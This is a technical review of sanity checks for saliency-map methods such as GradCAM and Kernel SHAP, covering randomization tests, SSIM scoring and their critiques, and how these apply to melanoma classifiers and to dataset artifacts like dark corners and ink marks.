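An edge detector would trace a lesion's border in the same way for any network, trained or not. Because an irregular border is a standard warning sign of melanoma, a dermatologist could easily take a saliency map that traces the lesion's edge as confirmation that the classifier relies on the border.

An edge-tracing method could also lead a developer to find dataset bias where there is none. The rim of a dark corner, an ink line and the marks on a ruler are among the sharpest edges in a dermoscopic image, so the method would highlight them wherever they appeared, even if the classifier ignored them. GradCAM's grid is too coarse to trace a border or a thin line, so this is mainly a risk with pixel-level maps. But a developer who wanted finer detail than GradCAM provides might switch to Guided GradCAM, which failed the randomization test that GradCAM passed.

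### How the similarity score affects the verdict

Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical cutoff for passing. They inspected the maps and calculated several similarity scores, including the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the rank correlation of the pixel values. The scores sometimes conflict. When they randomized Inception v3, the SSIM of the GradCAM maps stayed about as high as that of the two failing methods. GradCAM would have failed on this network by SSIM alone, but they counted it as a pass because they saw its maps change.

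SSIM compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For a patch A in one map and the matching patch B in the other, the score is:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average of the values in a patch and σ² is their variance. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the two patches tend to be bright in the same places, and zero if their patterns are unrelated. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For values between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009.

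If both patches have the same average, the first fraction equals 1 and only the second one matters:

| Relation between the patches | Variance of each | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Partly similar patterns | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated patterns | 0.04 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Both blank | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row may explain GradCAM's high score. GradCAM sets negative values to zero, so large parts of its maps can be blank. If three quarters of the patches were blank in both maps and the rest had nothing in common, the average SSIM would still be about 0.75. The maps are also very smooth because they are enlarged from a small grid, so they are often nearly flat within the 5-pixel-wide windows that Adebayo and colleagues used to calculate SSIM.

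Noisy maps have the opposite problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that, for patches with fixed averages and no negative covariance, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most:

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With both variances at 0.04, this is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011, as in the third row. Since low similarity counts as success, a method that ignored the classifier and drew new random noise each time would get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. In a calibration that fits the theorem, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise and found an average SSIM of 0.0003.

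Gradient maps are often noisy, which may account for some of their success in the test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can't separate the effect of randomizing the network from the amount of noise in the method. Kernel SHAP's random sampling also adds noise, so the SSIM of 0.92 that Young and colleagues measured between repeat runs is a useful baseline. Only an SSIM well below that would be evidence that the maps depend on the weights.

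Whether researchers keep or ignore the signs of the values in a map can also change whether a method passes. In Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients stayed high if they ignored the signs, but if they kept them, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this point in a reply and argued that their method passes with signed maps.

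Kernel SHAP also produces signed maps. In the earlier example with skin-colored fill, the lesion had a value of 0.375 and the dark corner −0.175. If random weights changed these to −0.375 and 0.175, the evidence from both regions would be reversed, but a map of absolute values would look the same. GradCAM doesn't have this problem because it removes negative values.

### What stays the same under random top layers

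Binder and colleagues' second objection, which applies even with a perfect similarity score, is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized.

The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and g is the upper part, which the test randomizes. If φ doesn't respond to some feature of the photograph, g gets no information about that feature, so the network can't use it whether g is trained or random. A faithful method should therefore give the feature a value near zero in both cases. Shapley values have this property, because a region that never changes the score gets a value of zero.

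Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12. They made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. The maps marked the surface of a lake and an area of grass as irrelevant both before and after randomization, and the outline of a fish was visible in both.

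The earlier GradCAM example, with a dark corner and a lesion on a 2-by-2 grid, works the same way. Randomizing the classification layer changes the filters' weights but not their responses. If the weights change from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.4, the corner's value falls from 2.0 to 0.4 and the lesion's rises from 0.6 to 1.2. The other two cells stay at zero whatever the weights are, so a faithful map shouldn't show a change there.

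Strong responses also tend to remain important after randomization. Suppose a filter with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of responses from the layer below, and every response in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution matches it is at most 6 percent. A dark lesion that produces strong responses in the lower layers would therefore probably stay prominent in the map after the top layers were randomized.

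ResNets preserve even more because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output had hardly changed either.

These arguments are about partly random networks. They are weaker when every layer is random, because φ then contains nothing learned. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the X-rays came from a fully random network, so these arguments can't explain why the maps matched.

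### The conflict with occlusion tests

If the randomization test measured how faithful a method is, its results should roughly agree with those of tests that alter the photograph. Binder and colleagues checked this on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each saliency method, they blurred the regions with the highest values one after another and recorded how far the network's score fell. The score should fall quickly if the map marks the regions the network relies on.

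Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Yet Guided Backpropagation clearly failed the randomization test, which plain gradients passed. The comparison didn't include GradCAM or Kernel SHAP.

An occlusion test is an imperfect standard because its result depends on what replaces the hidden region, as with the fill values in Kernel SHAP. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered photographs are partly implausible. But the test examines the network that people will use. Binder and colleagues question whether maps from a random network, which people won't use, are relevant to any practical use of a trained model.

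Several of LRP's inventors co-wrote the paper, so they had a reason to find fault with a test on which LRP does poorly. The theorems hold regardless of who proved them, and anyone can check the calculation showing that the test favors noise. The occlusion results deserve more caution because they involve choices such as blurring and patch size.

### Confounding by the choice of photographs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a randomization test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background, so a trained network relies on the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because even random filters can give a useful representation of an image. If both saliency maps highlight the digit, they look alike, even though the method may have described both networks correctly.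 Yona and Greenfeld suspect this also happens with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centered object.

In their terms, the task is a confounder. It determines how researchers train the network and also which pictures they use to test the maps, and both affect the result. To isolate the effect of the network, they average over several tasks in which the same picture could occur:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

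Let S(x; M) be the saliency map of picture x for network M, where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. If the saliency method ignores the network, S(x; Mₜ) and S(x; M′) are identical for every task. A clear difference between them on even one task therefore shows that the method depends on the network.

Researchers designed tasks that should make trained and random networks respond to different things. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones. Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on a complete digit.

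In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and a second to identify the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. The networks were given the same pictures, but the maps highlighted the shape for the first and the digit for the second.

A third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. Yona and Greenfeld divided ten classes into two groups of five, put one picture from each group side by side in random order, and used the class from the first group as the label, so an espresso next to a baboon was labelled "espresso". They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77 percent accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient maps highlighted both pictures for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

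These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, contrary to its result in the original test, but not that it does so reliably, since the evidence is mostly example maps. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test GradCAM or Kernel SHAP.

They don't discuss skin, but their objection probably applies to dermoscopy. A typical dermoscopic image shows one lesion near the center, surrounded by fairly plain skin, much like a digit on an empty background. The lesion is usually darker and more textured than the skin, so a random network could respond to it too. If the trained and random networks produced similar maps, researchers couldn't tell whether the method was insensitive to the weights or both networks had responded to the only object in the picture.

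A photograph with a dark corner is more like the paired images, because the map could highlight the lesion, the corner or both. It makes a better test if researchers know which of these the network uses. They can arrange this by adding an artifact to the training images themselves, and Adebayo later took part in such experiments.

### Rejecting methods and ranking them

Some of this criticism concerns a use of the test that Adebayo and colleagues did not propose. They presented it as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and hoped it would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test similarly, as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

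Critics of randomization tests accept the principle behind them. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the network's behavior and therefore the map. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both pass. Yona and Greenfeld also agree that a method used to debug a network should depend on that network, but think this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the available methods.

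This condition is weak. If someone flipped every GradCAM map from left to right, the flipped maps would have the same rank correlations and practically the same SSIM as the originals, so they would pass whenever GradCAM passed. But they would show a dark corner on the wrong side of the photograph.

Kernel SHAP and GradCAM could also pass the test while missing the effect of dark corners. When Kernel SHAP fills masked regions with black, it gives a black corner a value of zero whatever the network. The lesion's value would still change with the weights, so the map as a whole could pass. A GradCAM map that leaves out evidence against melanoma could pass for the same reason. A developer who cares about corners could compare the maps in the corner regions alone. With black fill, the values there would be zero before and after randomization, so the failure would be obvious.

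Developers can also adapt a method to pass randomization tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a small change to gradient × input and LRP. The original methods use the gradient for the chosen class. The modified versions compare the gradients for all classes and set some pixels to zero, and both passed. The change may have improved the maps, but passing doesn't establish that. The paper calls for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

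A failed test also has more than one possible explanation. The method may ignore the weights, the lower layers may have preserved part of the network's behavior, or the photograph may have only one thing to highlight. Later experiments suggest that the original rejection of Guided Backpropagation was too broad, but the X-ray result is still a good reason not to trust its maps on medical images without further tests.

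### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the parameter randomization test. Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

To reduce noise in the saliency maps, their Smooth version makes 50 copies of each photograph, adds slightly different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. It does this for both the trained and the randomized network, then compares the averages. Averaging cancels much of the noise that could otherwise make the maps look different. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, which supports the suspicion that noise had helped these methods in the original test. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

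Their Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and compares the trained network with a fully random one:

score = [ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values. To calculate it, Hedström and colleagues sort the values into bins and add up −p × log(p), where p is the share of values in each bin. If a map for the trained network has 70 percent of its values in one bin and 10 percent in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map has 25 percent in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A positive score means the map became more complex, which they expect when the network has lost what it learned.

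This avoids the problems with SSIM and layer order, but the bins only count how many pixels have each value, not where those pixels are. If a GradCAM blob moved from a dark corner to the lesion without changing shape, the score would be zero, even though the explanation would be completely different.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset, with randomly generated maps for comparison. The rankings changed considerably between the original and Efficient tests, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient methods. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked below the random maps by small margins. No method was consistently best. All ten methods produced maps that changed at least somewhat when the network became random, so they all passed the simple yes-or-no test. The ten included GradientSHAP, a gradient-based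 relative of Kernel SHAP, but not Kernel SHAP itself.

They also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. In all 16 settings, at least one revised version scored higher than the original, but in one case the difference was only 0.001. The best score in any setting was 0.74. The revisions improve the test but don't make it precise enough to rank GradCAM against other methods with confidence.

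### Results on other kinds of network

Researchers still use the original test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied cascading randomization to HiT, a modified vision transformer. HiT calculates its class score by adding contributions from separate image patches, and these contributions form the saliency map. Randomizing the final classification layer reduced the correlations with the original map to below 0.5, and they stayed low as more layers were randomized.

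Jeanneret and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. Their better evidence comes from the design of the network and from a test in which they started with a blank image and restored the most important patches first. On ImageNet, the average class probability as patches were restored was 0.57 with HiT's own maps and 0.49 with GradCAM maps of the same network. They also note that their maps show where the network made its decision but not which features it used there.

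In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three networks that locate and name objects in photographs, and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed greatly when the weights of EfficientDet-D0 were randomized. That network has no ReLU functions, so the method discards none of the gradient and works like a plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and the SSIM stayed high even though the pattern had moved across the image.

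Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 photographs for this test and judged many of the maps by eye, so their ranking of the networks is uncertain. But the differences were large enough to support their advice to test each combination of network and saliency method separately. GradCAM passed on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, but that does not show that it would pass on a network retrained to recognize melanoma.

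## Sanity checks run on melanoma classifiers

Young and colleagues chose GradCAM partly because it had passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but they wanted to check it again on dermoscopic images. Kernel SHAP had no record of passing such tests. So Young and colleagues trained their own melanoma classifiers and ran three checks on both methods.

### Thirty models from one dataset

Young and colleagues used 5,403 nevi and 614 melanomas, fewer than the full HAM10000 set contains, probably because they kept one photograph of each lesion. They set aside 200 images of each class for testing, which left 414 melanomas. They added altered copies to bring the total to 1,656. This is exactly four times 414, which suggests that they removed the test images before copying, so that no altered version of a test melanoma got into the training data.

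Young and colleagues then drew 15 random subsets of 818 images and trained 30 models on them. Every model was a retrained Inception network, but they differed in training settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the size of the new layer. An automatic search chose these settings based on the results of earlier attempts. The researchers wanted to compare a range of models rather than pick a single one for its results.

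The average AUC was 85 percent, with little variation between models. The average sensitivity was 87 percent, so a typical model flagged about 174 of the 200 test melanomas.

The 30 models had similar AUCs but often got different images wrong. However, at least 25 of them misclassified the same 17 test images. Three primary care physicians got 4, 5 and 6 of these 17 right. Guessing would have got 8 or 9 right on average, so the photographs seem to have been misleading. A few of the labels could also be wrong.

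*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. Every model in that study misclassified the same 823 dermoscopic images, but random errors would have produced only zero to three such images. The paper suggests that difficult images could be responsible, but so could shared training data and network designs. Young and colleagues' 30 models shared both training data and network design, so their maps may be more alike than those of unrelated classifiers.

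### Repeating the run, randomizing layers and changing the model

To check reproducibility, Young and colleagues ran each method twice on the same photograph with the same model. To check whether the maps depended on the model, they took one randomly chosen network and replaced the weights of selected layers with random numbers, starting near the output and moving towards the input. Finally, they compared the maps from three models that all had an AUC of 85 percent. They measured the differences with SSIM and inspected the maps by eye.

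| What changed between the two maps | Drop in SSIM, GradCAM | Drop in SSIM, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model, second run) | 0% | 8% |
| Random weights, first selected layer | 23% | 17% |
| Random weights, second layer | 4% | 3% |
| Random weights, third layer | 3% | 5% |
| Random weights, fourth layer | 2% | 3% |
| Random weights, fifth layer | 4% | 7% |
| A different model with the same AUC | about 20% | about 20% |

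Kernel SHAP's drop between repeat runs averaged 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Young and colleagues concluded that both GradCAM and Kernel SHAP passed the sanity checks.

### How to read the layer figures

The paper gives the five layer figures in a caption and doesn't explain whether they should be added together, which matters a lot for Kernel SHAP. If each figure came from randomizing one layer while the others kept their trained weights, the SSIM for the second layer would be 0.97, higher than the 0.92 from running the method twice on an unchanged network. Random weights shouldn't make the maps more repeatable, so this interpretation works only if Young and colleagues reused the same random samples for both maps. The same problem arises if they compared each map with the one from the previous step.

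It seems more likely that the layers stayed random as the test went on, every map was compared with the original, and each figure is the additional drop. The five drops then add up to 36 percent for GradCAM and 35 percent for Kernel SHAP, leaving SSIMs of about 0.64 and 0.65. If each percentage is instead relative to the previous score, the final SSIMs are 0.67 and 0.69.

Under this interpretation, sampling noise mostly affects the first Kernel SHAP figure. About 8 of the 17 points could come from noise alone, which leaves roughly 9 for the random weights. The later drops of 3 to 7 points are no larger than the noise between two runs, but they could still be real. Every comparison with the original map contains about the same amount of noise, and an average over hundreds of photographs could reveal a drop as small as 3 points. On a single photograph, a developer couldn't tell such a drop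 from chance. Young and colleagues give no margins of error for the layer figures and don't report repeating the test with other random weights.

### Whether both methods pass

GradCAM passes if the test is only whether the maps depend on the weights. It has no randomness, so its SSIM would stay at 1 if it ignored the weights, but it fell by 23 percent at the first step. Kernel SHAP's maps vary between runs even with the same weights, so to pass, its SSIM has to fall below its repeat-run score. It probably does, since the drop was 17 percent, compared with 8 percent between repeat runs.

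The size of the change is harder to interpret. Replacing the weights of a layer near the output should ruin a classifier's ability to recognize melanoma, but it changed the maps about as much as switching to another classifier with an AUC of 85 percent (23 percent against 20 for GradCAM, and 17 against 20 for Kernel SHAP). So the SSIM between two maps doesn't show whether the second network has learned anything about skin. Only the total after all five layers, if the figures can be added together, is clearly larger than the difference between two good models.

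This doesn't mean that the methods failed. Two good models have different weights and may rely on different features, so their maps should differ. Binder and colleagues' argument, that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random, also applies here. But Young and colleagues set no pass mark in advance, and the paper doesn't make clear what result would have counted as a failure. With a low enough pass mark, almost any method that uses the network would pass.

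Young and colleagues also didn't run the label randomization test, which would have been useful for finding dataset bias. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between dark corners and the diagnosis. If maps from a network trained on shuffled labels still highlighted the corners as often, the highlighting would probably not be evidence that the original network had learned that link. The result would need careful interpretation, because a network that memorizes its training images might use the corners to tell them apart. But they had already trained 30 models on small subsets, so training a few more would have added little work.

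Young and colleagues are careful to claim only that the two methods "pass some basic sanity checks", and they add that more work is needed before the maps can give clinically meaningful information. Their visual inspection also matters, because SSIM can stay high when a GradCAM map has visibly changed. They published their code and all 30 trained models, which is more than most developers of medical classifiers do, so other researchers could settle the question of the layer figures. The guide to the code lists separate folders for the layer experiments and the comparison of models, and names the software libraries for the two saliency methods. It doesn't give the image size, the fill value for Kernel SHAP or the layers randomized.

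### Later comparisons on skin lesions

Sun, Chakraborti and Noble tested GradCAM, Kernel SHAP and LIME in *A comparative study of explainer modules applied to automated skin lesion classification* (2020). They trained a small network from scratch on all seven diagnoses in HAM10000. The network had a balanced accuracy of 64 percent and classified 42 percent of the melanomas as benign. The researchers left hair in the photographs to see whether the network used it.

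Sun and colleagues report that all three methods' maps change when the network's weights are random, but give no figures. They call this "an insufficient confirmation" of fidelity, because a map can look poor if the method misrepresents the network or if the network has not learned much. To reduce the second problem, they chose nine photographs from the classes the network handled best, all classified with at least 99 percent confidence, and checked whether the methods agreed.

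LIME and Kernel SHAP disagreed on three of the nine photographs. GradCAM highlighted the lesion in eight and produced no map for the ninth. Sun and colleagues traced the missing map to softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. At nearly 100 percent confidence, the probability hardly changes when the score does, so the gradient falls to zero. GradCAM's inventors defined it with the raw score, which avoids this problem, and Young and colleagues describe their version the same way. The failure therefore seems to come from the implementation, but a developer who made the same mistake would lose the maps for the photographs the classifier was most certain about.

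Neither agreement between methods nor a highlighted lesion proves that a map is faithful. In some photographs, GradCAM highlighted areas that both other methods had marked as evidence against the diagnosis. Sun and colleagues couldn't say whether GradCAM or the other two were right, because they didn't know what the network had used.

The repeat runs give more detail than the single figure of 0.92. Kernel SHAP's maps still varied between runs with the photograph divided into 100 regions and 5,000 samples per map. High-value regions inside the lesion kept their sign, but low-value regions of surrounding skin did not. Dividing the photograph into 50 larger regions made the maps more stable. Dark corners lie in the surroundings, so if a classifier relies on a corner only slightly, one Kernel SHAP map may show it and the next may not, a difference that an average SSIM for the whole map would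 hide.

Sun and colleagues also tried a check that needs no random weights: they compared maps for two different diagnoses of the same photograph. In one case, the network gave 75 percent to nevus and 24 percent to the correct answer, a vascular lesion, and all three methods produced clearly different maps for the two. In another, it gave 95 percent to dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, and 0.2 percent to the correct answer, nevus. The two GradCAM maps were almost the same, and Kernel SHAP's values for nevus were too close to zero to be useful. These are single examples, but they suggest comparing maps across diagnoses as a precaution. If GradCAM highlights a dark corner as strongly for nevus as for melanoma, the map doesn't show which diagnosis the corner supports.

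For melanomas that the network confidently misclassified as nevi, LIME and Kernel SHAP sometimes contradicted each other. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large weight that Kernel SHAP gives to versions of the photograph with only one visible region. A network trained on whole lesions may give meaningless scores for a small piece of one. Sun and colleagues had no independent evidence of which map was correct, so their explanation remains a guess, though it is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out photographs.

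### Stability and robustness scores

*Robustness, Stability, and Fidelity of Explanations* (Saarela and Geogieva, 2022) tested LIME and integrated gradients on another network trained on HAM10000. The network was 80 percent accurate over the seven diagnoses. The paper didn't test GradCAM or Kernel SHAP, but its three measures could apply to either.

Stability was the percentage of 2,003 test photographs for which two runs produced exactly the same map. Integrated gradients scored 100 percent and LIME scored zero. This is a harsh standard for any method that uses random sampling. Kernel SHAP would probably also score zero, even though Young and colleagues found that its maps looked nearly identical across runs.

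For robustness, Saarela and Geogieva compared each photograph with others of the same class and took the largest ratio between the difference in maps and the difference in images:

L(xᵢ) = maxⱼ ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here E(x) is the saliency map of photograph x, and a lower ratio is better. They write that integrated gradients was more robust in every class, but their table shows the opposite, with melanoma averages of 0.0014 for integrated gradients and 0.0004 for LIME. It isn't clear whether the table or the text is wrong. Comparing the two methods is also a problem because they measure importance in different units, and doubling every value in a map doubles the ratio.

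The fidelity measure was the share of photographs for which LIME's simplified formula predicted the same diagnosis as the network, and LIME got 100 percent. Kernel SHAP would also get 100 percent, whatever its fill value, because its formula always matches the network's score for the whole photograph.

None of these measures requires the map to depend on the network. A method that returned the same centered blob for every photograph would have perfect stability and robustness. Randomizing the weights would reveal this flaw because the map would stay the same, so that test is worth keeping despite its weaknesses.

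Some developers skip such tests and check whether the maps look medically sensible. *MelanomaNet* (2025) describes a classifier whose GradCAM maps are scored by their average brightness over the lesion and along a widened band at its border, which is meant to confirm that the network uses clinically relevant features. However, an edge detector would also do well on the border score, even though it uses no network. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2024) compares seven explanation methods on a network trained on ISIC images. GradCAM and SHAP were among the methods that revealed biases, but the explanations were too incomplete to make the model transparent.

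### A pass mark from chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) ran the randomization test on chest X-ray models with an explicit criterion for passing. They retrained Inception v3 on two datasets, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia, and randomized its layers from top to bottom.

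Their threshold for each method is the average SSIM between its maps of two different X-rays, calculated over 50 random pairs using the trained network. A method passes if, after every layer is randomized, the SSIM between its new map and the original is below this threshold. The reasoning is that erasing everything the network has learned should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient. Noisy methods don't get the advantage that Binder and colleagues described, because their maps of different patients already have little in common, which makes their threshold low.

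GradCAM passed on both datasets. Five of the eight methods failed on the collapsed lung dataset, and two failed on the pneumonia dataset. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which had failed in the original experiments, passed on both, while the plain gradient map failed on collapsed lungs. The test didn't include Kernel SHAP.

The same pass mark would have been useful for the melanoma classifiers. Most dermoscopic images show one lesion near the center, so the maps of two different patients may look quite similar. If their average SSIM were 0.75, both methods would pass with final scores of about 0.65, but if it were 0.5, both would fail. Young and colleagues could have calculated this average from the maps they had. They would also have needed to randomize the whole network, since randomizing only five selected layers may leave much of it intact.

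Arun and colleagues had published a shorter test on the pneumonia images earlier that year, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which used rank correlation and overlap with the marked area of disease as measures. GradCAM's maps changed a great deal under random weights, but those of the plain gradient and one form of integrated gradients did not. GradCAM passed in both papers, while the other two methods passed only in the later one, on the same dataset, so their results depended on how the researchers measured similarity.

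The shorter paper, by Arun and colleagues, also includes the label test that Young and colleagues left out. They flipped labels at random, retrained the network and measured how well the maps overlapped the pneumonia. GradCAM was again the most sensitive method. This is the closest available evidence that GradCAM's maps depend on the labels in a medical classifier, but chest X-rays are gray images with a fairly fixed layout and have little in common with photographs of moles.

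### When two good models give different maps

Like Young and colleagues, Arun and colleagues compared the maps of two separately trained Inception networks, but they interpreted differences between the maps in the opposite way. Young and colleagues took a difference of 20 percent as a sign that the maps were sensitive to the model. Arun and colleagues counted differences between equally good models against a method and required an SSIM of at least 0.5. GradCAM met this threshold for pneumonia but not for collapsed lungs. The maps from Young and colleagues' models, with an SSIM of about 0.8, would easily meet it.

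A low SSIM therefore counts as a good result in one paper and a bad one in the other, and neither interpretation can be right in every case. A faithful method should give different maps for classifiers that rely on different features and similar maps for classifiers that rely on the same ones. Young and colleagues conclude that models with the same AUC can reach their predictions by "completely different rationales", with one of them apparently relying on the dark corners. That may be true, but a 20 percent difference in SSIM can't establish it without independent evidence of which features each model used.

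Arun and colleagues, who tested how well the maps located disease, give an example of how this can go wrong. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, which a network may learn to recognize. Much of the tube lies outside the marked area of disease, so a map that correctly highlighted it would score lower.

### Random networks as a control

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Young and colleagues' randomization test on a skin-lesion classifier, although a medical journal may have published one. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, shows how a new version might look. It uses fully randomized networks as one of several controls. If a difference in GradCAM's performance between groups of mammograms also appears with random weights, it can't be caused by what the network learned. Another control, which uses no network, subtracts slightly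 and heavily blurred copies of a mammogram from each other to mark small spots that stand out from their surroundings. A similar filter for dark areas would show how much of a melanoma classifier's saliency map could come from the photograph alone.

The study then tests faithfulness separately, by replacing the most and least highlighted pixels with values from their neighbors and comparing the drops in the classifier's score. The ranking of methods in such tests can depend on how they are scored. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, GradCAM did best when the score covered the whole sequence of deletions, but another method did better when only the most highlighted regions counted. The two methods had similar scores overall, though their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

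## Biases found by reading saliency maps

### The dark corners

After the sanity checks, Young and colleagues examined maps from a random selection of their models for signs of dataset bias. Most maps showed nothing clinically clear at the resolution they used, but several suggested that a model was using a spurious correlation, most notably those that highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

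For example, Young and colleagues gave an image of a melanoma to two models, both with an AUC of 85 percent. The first model classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.999. The second misclassified it as a nevus with a confidence of 0.996, and both its GradCAM and its Kernel SHAP map highlighted the corners of the image. They concluded that the second model had learned to use the corners.

This is reasonable evidence that the corners mattered to the second model, because two very different methods highlighted the same place. Young and colleagues also drew the conclusion only about the second model, although the first received the same photograph, which makes it less likely that the maps highlight any dark edge.

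The evidence that the corners caused the mistake is weaker, because the model might have called the lesion a nevus without them. Kernel SHAP assigns each region a number, so it produced an estimate of how much the corners lowered the melanoma score, but the paper doesn't report that estimate. Rerunning the model with the corners covered would have been the most direct check, but Young and colleagues didn't do this.

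Young and colleagues don't say how many photographs the dark corners affected. Three models and 400 test photographs would give 1,200 maps per method, and a set that size could include a few striking maps even if the corners rarely changed a diagnosis. They also didn't count how often dark corners appear among the nevi and melanomas in the training images. Without that count, we can't tell whether the second model learned a bias of HAM10000 as a whole or a chance pattern in its own small sample. They acknowledge that their small dataset raised the risk of overfitting, and therefore of finding spurious correlations.

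### Discarding predictions with suspicious maps

Young and colleagues expected that nobody would have time to inspect the maps for a large test set. They suggested that doctors instead check the map when making a diagnosis, and ignore the prediction if the map clearly highlights an irrelevant part of the photograph. They warned that a map highlighting the lesion does not show that the model has learned anything clinically meaningful.

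In their example, this rule would have caught a melanoma that the model classified as benign with high confidence. But they didn't test the rule, so we don't know how many correct predictions it would discard. It also needs an outline of the lesion and a cutoff for how much of the map may fall outside that outline.

GradCAM's melanoma map leaves out evidence against melanoma, so a developer would have to apply the rule to the map for the diagnosis the model gave, in this case nevus.

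### Measuring saliency on ink

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that maps of individual photographs can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Rare artifacts are especially easy to miss. The ISIC 2019 training set has 25,331 images, and according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), annotators marked colored patches in 184 of them. A developer who looked at maps of 100 random training images would have a 48 percent chance of seeing no patches.

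In *Global Saliency* (2019), Pfau, Albert Young and colleagues measured saliency on an artifact across a whole dataset. The dataset contained 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs of skin lesions, many with ink doctors had drawn to mark the biopsy site. Ink appeared in 48 percent of the nevi, 58 percent of the melanomas and 76 percent of the actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage.

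They trained one network to find the inked pixels and another to make the diagnosis. For each photograph, they then averaged the saliency over the ink:

m = (1/|A|) Σ g(i, j), summed over the pixels (i, j) in A

Here A is the set of inked pixels and g is the saliency map. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels whose values add up to the model's confidence of 0.90, and the values of the 500 inked pixels add up to 0.10. The average value is 0.0002 on the ink and about 0.00008 elsewhere, so an inked pixel counts on average roughly 2.4 times as much as one without ink. Averaging m over all the photographs of one diagnosis gives that diagnosis's global saliency.

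This only works if the maps of different photographs use the same scale. Pfau and colleagues used competitive gradient × input, whose values approximately add up to the confidence, and GradCAM, whose values don't, so they rescaled the results for each dataset. As a second summary, they measured the share of a map's brightest 2 percent of pixels that lay on ink, which doesn't depend on the scale.

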